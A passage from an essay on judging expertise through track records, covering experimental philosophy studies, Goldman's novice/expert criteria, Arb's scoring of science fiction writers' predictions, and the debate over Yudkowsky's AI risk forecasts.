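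Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, splits this defence into two claims. One is that philosophers are masters, whose verdicts on cases are far better than other people's. A chess player rated 2400 loses to a club player rated 1800 in about 0.6% of games, and nothing like this gap has turned up in philosophy. In one study, about 84% of philosophers of language and 77% of laypeople gave the standard philosophical answer that the name "Gödel" would still refer to the mathematician we call Gödel if he had stolen his famous theorem from someone else. Philosophers also get little of the prompt, clear feedback that chess players use to improve, although Williamson thinks philosophical training includes some of it.

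A small gap between philosophers and laypeople doesn't show that philosophers judge badly. Both groups may judge well, since laypeople use names and talk about knowledge every day. But in that case, a philosopher's verdict deserves hardly more trust than anyone else's.

The more modest claim is that philosophers resist distractions better. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested this by comparing how five well-known biases affect moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man could make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while the philosophers' answers did not clearly differ. But in a version of the disease problem, the wording swayed philosophers as well as laypeople. Across all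 five cases, the wording affected both groups, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann call the philosophers' occasional advantage "cold comfort" because nobody can tell in advance which biases they will resist.

Some of the evidence against philosophers' judgement has not held up. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether a story was about "you" or about someone else, but Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study found no such effect. But *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that even experts' views on free will were related to their personalities. Warmer, more outgoing people were more likely to think that we can be free even if earlier events determine everything we do. Warmth seems unlikely to help people see the truth about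 responsibility, but nobody has a way to check.

A better defence is that philosophers give arguments, which readers can judge for themselves, rather than asking anyone to trust their intuitions. Horvath finds this convincing, and notes that Edmund Gettier gave a reason for his verdict even in the most famous case in the theory of knowledge: the person's belief was true only by coincidence. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* adds that people who understand moral problems better should also judge them better, other things being equal. This is plausible, but it applies only to judgements that people reach by using their understanding, and arguments may affect our verdicts less than we think. In one experiment that Horvath describes, neither an argument for a verdict on a case like Gettier's nor one against it had a significant effect on what people concluded.

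*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists of. Their opinion has some value, but they are rating their own profession, and none of them has a track record to support it.

### When a good forecaster speaks about ethics

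Suppose Bill Flack, the retired forecaster with about three hundred scored answers, gave an opinion on whether the law should allow doctors to help dying patients end their lives. Part of his answer would be factual, such as how many patients would choose to die because relatives pressured them. If he did the research, his record is some reason to trust him on this, though less than on the kinds of question he usually answers. The rest would be about how much that harm matters compared with the suffering of patients who want to die and can't.

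Suppose Kate would support the law if fewer than 5 in 100 of these deaths resulted from pressure, and Laura only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 did.

| Flack's estimate of deaths resulting from pressure | Kate | Laura |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Against | Against |
| 1 in 100 | For | Against |
| 1 in 10,000 | For | For |

If Flack says 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, his estimate settles the argument, provided they trust it. If he says 1 in 100, they can both trust him completely and still disagree. If he adds that the law should pass, he is applying his own limit, and his three hundred answers are no evidence that it is better than Laura's. A third friend who thinks that helping someone to die is always wrong has no limit, so Flack's estimate would have no bearing on that friend's decision.

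The same division works in metaphysics. A neuroscientist's record of predicting experimental results supports their claim about when the brain activity behind a decision begins. Drawing a conclusion about free will from that claim also requires a guess about what "free" means, which the record doesn't support.

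## How an outsider can weigh one thinker's record

Kate and Laura can rely on Bill Flack's estimate because he has a scored record. Most thinkers don't have one, so an outsider deciding how far to believe a thinker usually has to go by some books, a few interviews, and another expert of equal standing who disagrees.

### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. Novices can't judge the experts by their own opinions on the subject, because they have none that they trust. Goldman compares them to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help novices judge experts in a similar way.

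One kind of evidence is how the experts argue. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a weak sign of who knows more, because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are.

Novices can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, and how other experts rate the two people, as shown by the degrees and jobs they have given them. But Goldman warns that if a guru has a thousand obedient followers, their agreement adds no evidence for the guru's opinion.

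An outsider can also consider the experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to notice, because the novice has no unbiased expert to compare the others with.

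The last kind of evidence is the experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best of the five.

### Answers that anyone can check later

Goldman argues that novices can use a track record because a question that is beyond them at one time can be easy for them at another. This answers the worry that someone who can't judge an astronomer's present answers can't judge the past ones either. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If someone keeps giving right answers before other people can check them, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

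The same reasoning applies to repairs. Most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can tell when it starts working again.

One right answer can be strong evidence if there were many possible answers. Correctly guessing which one of 10,000 medicines will cure a patient is about as unlikely as calling 13 coin tosses in a row. So a short record of detailed predictions can be stronger evidence than a long record of answers to yes-or-no questions.

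Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. But Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally learn the track records of the experts in a particular dispute. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks these difficulties are much worse than Goldman allows. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, he accepts that all five kinds of evidence are relevant, but argues that using them well requires the expertise that novices lack. For example, when new brake pads work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Finding that out would require comparing many drivers sent to different mechanics at random.

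Levy's main examples are long-running public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which both sides include people with excellent credentials and each accuses the other of groupthink or of being motivated by money. Scientists do depend on grants and on one another's work, and only someone who knows a field well can tell whether they depend on one another too much. Levy concludes that novices who use the five kinds of evidence to settle such a dispute are doing something very like epistemic trespassing.

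He thinks that in practice people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Someone who starts with good sources will usually end up with good experts, but someone who starts with bad ones can check credentials and funding just as carefully and end up with bad experts.

Levy's objection is weaker against track records than against other kinds of evidence. Levy argues that if a record were easy to interpret, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. That is plausible for climate change, which thousands of people have argued about for decades. It is less plausible for a single author's predictions, because usually nobody has collected them, as Thomas Friedman's case showed.

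But Levy's objection applies again when the outsider uses the record to judge the thinker's other claims. Anyone can check an astronomer's eclipse predictions, but it takes some knowledge of both subjects to decide how much their accuracy supports the astronomer's views on the origin of life.

### When everyone follows the best record

Huang, in *Track Records*, uses a computer model to show that a community could go wrong by relying on records even if they were perfect and open to everyone. In the model, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing between 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%. Each tosses the coin once per round and updates their opinion, some more sloppily than others. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far.

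In one version, the scientists rank each other by track record but don't change their opinions in response. Over 100 rounds, the scientists with the highest standing increasingly have the most accurate opinions. In the other version, each scientist also moves towards the average opinion of those with the best records. On average over 600 runs, this makes the scientists less accurate and makes standing a much poorer guide to who is right.

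Huang's explanation is that the early leaders are partly lucky and the others copy them, so the leaders' mistakes spread. Soon everybody has nearly the same opinion, and it is hard to tell them apart by their records. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, one person who says 70% and another who says 72% would need to predict about 8,400 tosses before the gap in their scores was likely to stand out from luck. This figure comes from the formula used earlier for comparing two forecasters.

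Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists listened to no one until the 51st round. It improved only a little when half of them chose whom to listen to at random, because they sometimes listened to poor judges. In real research, waiting is often too expensive, and each scientist has a good reason to listen to the best people and leave the random choices to others.

The model is about experts who copy each other, so it isn't an argument against an outsider who reads a record without influencing it. But it weakens the popular shortcut of trusting whoever has the highest standing in a field. It also suggests asking whether a thinker's good record consists of their own judgements. Someone who copied a lucky leader has the same record as the leader, and that record is just as poor a guide to what they will do when there is nobody to copy.

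### Judging people by their other opinions

An outsider who can't find a record of predictions might look at a thinker's opinions on settled questions. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, proposes doing this for contrarians, people who reject a widely held view. He guesses that someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because some people are drawn to contrarian views in general. Others reject a popular view because they have looked into it carefully and it is wrong. If we could identify them, we could pay attention to their opinions on open questions.

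Yudkowsky proposes polling thousands of educated people about many controversial views and using a few settled questions as anchors. The people who get the anchors right are the "correct contrarians". If they were unusually sympathetic to cold fusion, he would take that as a reason to look into it more deeply. He says he has never heard of anyone running such a survey, and he would rather judge the arguments themselves where he can.

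He chose three anchor questions whose answers he considered beyond doubt. He thinks that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality) is true, and that philosophers' "zombies", beings physically just like us but without consciousness, could not exist.

One reader objected that a person who can't follow the mathematics of quantum physics shouldn't be sure about many-worlds while physicists disagree about it. The reply was that an anchor only has to be true, not easy. This is correct, but whoever decides which answers are true will judge the contrarians who agree with them to be the correct ones.

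We can calculate how much damage a wrong anchor does. Suppose that a fifth of contrarians are good judges, who get each question right 80% of the time, and that the rest do no better than tossing a coin. Suppose also that people's answers to the three anchors are independent. Someone who agrees with the picker on all three is then a good judge with a probability of

$$\frac{0.2\times0.8^3}{0.2\times0.8^3+0.8\times0.5^3}=\frac{0.1024}{0.2024}=51\%$$

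provided the picker has all three right. If the picker has one of them wrong, a good judge will agree with all three with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2.

| Anchors the picker has wrong | Chance that someone who agrees with all three is a good judge |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| One | 20% |
| Two | 6% |
| All three | 2% |

One wrong anchor cancels the other two and leaves the picker at the original 20%. With two wrong anchors, the method mostly selects bad judges. The picker can't tell from the results which row applies, because the method always selects people who share the picker's opinions.

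A longer list of questions doesn't solve this. Yudkowsky noticed that his three questions have more in common with one another than with, say, the science of diet, so being right about them may not show much about a thinker's judgment on diet. But he also saw that adding more varied questions makes it more likely that one of the anchor answers is wrong.

It is safer to use questions that an event has settled, such as whether a drug worked in a large trial, and to count only people who answered before the result. Two people who disagree could also choose the questions together, from those on which they already agree. Elga thought Kate and Laura lacked this common ground on abortion.

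### Rebuilding a record from books

Many thinkers have made plenty of checkable predictions, but these are scattered through decades of writing. In 2022 the research consultancy Arb compiled the prediction records of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

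Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had asked how well earlier thinkers predicted the future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky explains that he chose these three because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction and because they were famous for their stories, not their predictions. The scorers used only their nonfiction.

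They gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them by computer and by hand for every prediction about technology. This matters because anyone can make a writer look good or bad by choosing what to quote. Heinlein predicted in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it. An admirer could quote the first and a critic the second.

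Most of the predictions had no date. The scorers usually gave these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. This is a rough method, because a prediction can be wrong by 2000 and right by 2030. They then rated how difficult each prediction was, from 1 for something people generally knew to 5 for something with no trend to go on. It is hard to do this fairly, because a prediction that came true tends to look obvious afterwards. In 1964, for example, Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth and do business from Tahiti or Bali. The scorers first rated this difficult and later lowered the rating to 3, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake.

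Vague wording caused the scorers the most trouble. Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a radar network covering a continent. The scorers marked this as correct because autopilots exist. When a reader pointed out that no central computer flies the planes, the scorers agreed to call it ambiguous, but the reader thought it was wrong.

The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages in the first two columns leave out ambiguous predictions. The last column shows how low or high the first figure would be if every ambiguous prediction counted as wrong or as right.

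| | All predictions | Difficult predictions | Range for all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 35% to 56% |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 right (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 40% to 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 right (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 28% to 39% |

These figures don't show whether Asimov or Clarke was the better predictor, because judging a few ambiguous cases differently would reverse their order. Heinlein was clearly worse on difficult predictions. On the strictest test, which covers only difficult predictions about technology that gave a definite date, Asimov got five right and one wrong. Another four were ambiguous or near misses, so his record is less impressive than five out of six.

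### Is half right any good?

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's was solid, and Heinlein was not serious. Overall he calls the three "mediocre", but not hopeless. He admits there is no clear standard to compare them with, so readers have to look at the predictions and decide how hard they were. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Getting about half of such predictions right is much harder than calling half of a set of coin tosses, because each prediction could have gone wrong in many ways.

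Scores for other futurists vary. Of the predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, about as many came true as didn't. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate.

Karnofsky distinguishes the charge that futurists predict poorly from the charge that they are overconfident, and he accepts the second. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague who studied the same evidence, read Kahn and Wiener as being 90 to 95% sure of their forecasts. If they were 90% sure and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every forecast a 50% chance. The same forecasts could still have been useful to readers if they had come with realistic probabilities. Karnofsky didn't ask Arb to work out how confident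 the three writers were, so we can't tell from the study whether they were well calibrated.

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, analyzed futurists' predictions himself and reached a much more negative conclusion than Karnofsky did. Careful people can disagree this much because the result depends heavily on which predictions they count and how they treat the vague ones. Karnofsky also had a stake in the answer, since a poor result would have been awkward for his argument about this century. An outsider can reduce these problems by setting the scoring rules before looking at any outcomes, or by asking a friend and a critic of the thinker to score the same list separately.

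### The dispute over Yudkowsky

People have also argued about the track record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the contrarian method. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though this was almost certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still put the risk this century in the low to middle single digits, as a percentage.

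He gave six examples, one of which was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the other five into account. The table lists those five and what has happened since.

| Yudkowsky's position | When | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction | 1999, aged about 20 | It didn't arrive |
| His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | It didn't |
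| A small team with little computing power could suddenly produce an AI that transforms the world | 2008 | AI has advanced over years, through enormous amounts of computing power and data, although a sudden jump could still come |
| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Around 2010 | No event has settled this |
| "Coherence arguments", which use the mathematics of rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave, are strong | 2016 | Researchers still disagree about what they show |

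Only the first two are plain failures. The third was a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who put more emphasis than Yudkowsky on computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks events have favoured Hanson on that point, but that Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end, and that Yudkowsky was more reasonable on some other points. The last two are evidence of poor judgement only for readers who accept Garfinkel's criticisms of the arguments.

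Yudkowsky has also come closer than some other forecasters on a question about AI progress. In late 2021 he gave AI a better than 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it less than 8%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave it 2.3%. AI reached the standard in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by about 2 to 1 and over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1. This is only one result, and none of these forecasters thought it likely.

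Garfinkel was open about how he chose his examples. He headed the list "some cherry-picked examples", said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%. These caveats weaken his case more than he seems to allow. Suppose two thinkers have each made 40 bold predictions, one with a 15% chance of error on each and the other with a 50% chance. A critic could find at least six errors by the second thinker almost every time, and by the first 57% of the time. So a list of six errors favours the view that a thinker is the less accurate one by less than 2 to 1. And if the critic was looking for dramatic mistakes, a list of them can't show that the thinker's mistakes tend to be dramatic.

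Garfinkel later explained that he had meant his list to cover the main belief guiding Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, but dropped that claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it. That rule would have been fairer, since it doesn't let the critic choose the mistakes, and the plans for nanotechnology and AI would probably both have qualified. Yudkowsky has disowned his writing from before 2003, and some readers thought it unfair to bring up opinions he held at 20. Garfinkel replied that few people that age start an institute because they expect a technology to kill everyone, and that the belief resembles the one Yudkowsky holds now.

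Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to Garfinkel's conclusion. He wrote that for people who think about unfamiliar problems, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had never said anything bold enough to be wrong. He thought that many people in the field had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

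Arb's figures support Ngo up to a point. Even Asimov and Clarke got about half of their difficult predictions wrong, so several misses shouldn't count heavily against an original thinker. But an original thinker can be wrong often without being overconfident. Someone who makes ten bold predictions, gives each a 40% chance and gets four right is well calibrated. Had they given each one 95%, they would have been just as original but a much worse guide to probabilities. Garfinkel has also pointed out that one way to be early is to be overconfident, since an overconfident person will accept an idea before the evidence for it exists.

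Garfinkel answered Ngo by separating the question of whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker from the question of whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He agreed with Ngo on the first. A thinker with ten strange ideas, one of them right and important, is well worth reading because readers can examine all ten and keep the good one, but deferring to that thinker would mean accepting the nine mistakes too.

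Ngo thought the probabilities rarely matter much, because most decisions depend on noticing the right considerations. He suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected views real weight. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that the probabilities can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity makes a lasting difference in only one possible future out of 10,000, compared with more than half of them if the chance is below 50%. So someone deciding what to read about AI can reasonably follow Ngo's advice, but someone dividing money between AI and pandemics needs the probability and should look for people whose probabilities have been reliable.

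Yudkowsky's main prediction, that AI will cause human extinction, is still open. Nobody would be left to credit him if it came true. If no catastrophe has happened by 2040, critics will count that against him, although he could reply that the danger is still to come. As with nuclear war, a decade without catastrophe will be weak evidence unless he has said how likely he thought such a decade was.

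### A procedure, with an example

An outsider who wants to know how much weight to give a thinker's opinion can follow these steps:

1. Write the claim down in a form that could turn out to be false. Separate the parts that resemble questions the thinker has answered before from the parts that don't.
2. Choose a set of texts before reading them, such as everything the thinker published in certain years, and list every prediction in it.
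3. Date the predictions and rate how surprising each was at the time, if possible before looking up what happened. Count the vague ones first as wrong and then as right, to see how much depends on them.
4. Compare the results with those of other people who made equally bold predictions, and with how sure the thinker sounded.
5. For each part of the claim, estimate how much of that skill should carry over.
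6. Ask where the opinion came from, including whether the thinker copied it and whether they have something to gain from it.

Suppose Martha, an engineer, has written a newsletter about energy for twelve years and is famous for predicting early that solar power would become cheap. She now says there is a 60% chance that civilisation will collapse by 2100. She agrees that "collapse" means that the world's population falls by half within ten years. She reasons that a lasting worldwide energy shortage has an 80% chance of happening and would have a 75% chance of causing a collapse, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

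Martha's readers remember her prediction about solar power, but an outsider who goes through every issue finds 80 predictions. Twenty-four of them only repeated what most engineers thought. Of the other 56, nearly all of which she had called certain, 16 came true, 20 didn't, and 20 were too vague to judge. She was therefore right on 44% of the 36 clear predictions, and her rate for all 56 could be anywhere from 29% to 64%, depending on how the vague ones are counted.

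To find out whether 44% is good, the outsider checks 36 equally bold and clear predictions from other energy newsletters and finds that nine, or 25%, came true. A gap that large would appear by luck about one time in twelve, so Martha is probably better than her rivals. Suppose her record is 1.5 standard deviations above their average and half of the variation between writers' records comes from skill. If her skill on the newsletter's questions has a correlation of 0.8 with skill at forecasting energy shortages, the carry-over formula puts her at about the 80th percentile of these writers on shortages. The newsletter doesn't cover how societies respond to disaster. If the correlation with skill on that subject is 0.2, she is at about the 58th percentile.

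Before reading Martha, the outsider put the chance of a lasting shortage at 20%, and used a historian's figure of 5% for the chance that such a shortage would cause a collapse. That makes the chance of both 1%. Her record is a fair reason to raise the first number, perhaps to 40%, but not to 80%, because fewer than half of the things she called certain have happened. Her opinion about collapse deserves about as much attention as any other thoughtful person's, so the outsider might raise the second number to 10%. The chance of both is now 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

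These adjustments are rough, and someone else might reasonably arrive at 2% or 8%. But nobody could get to 60% from Martha's record alone, because most of the gap comes from her claim that a shortage would bring civilisation down. If she has an argument for that claim, the outsider can take it back to the historian.
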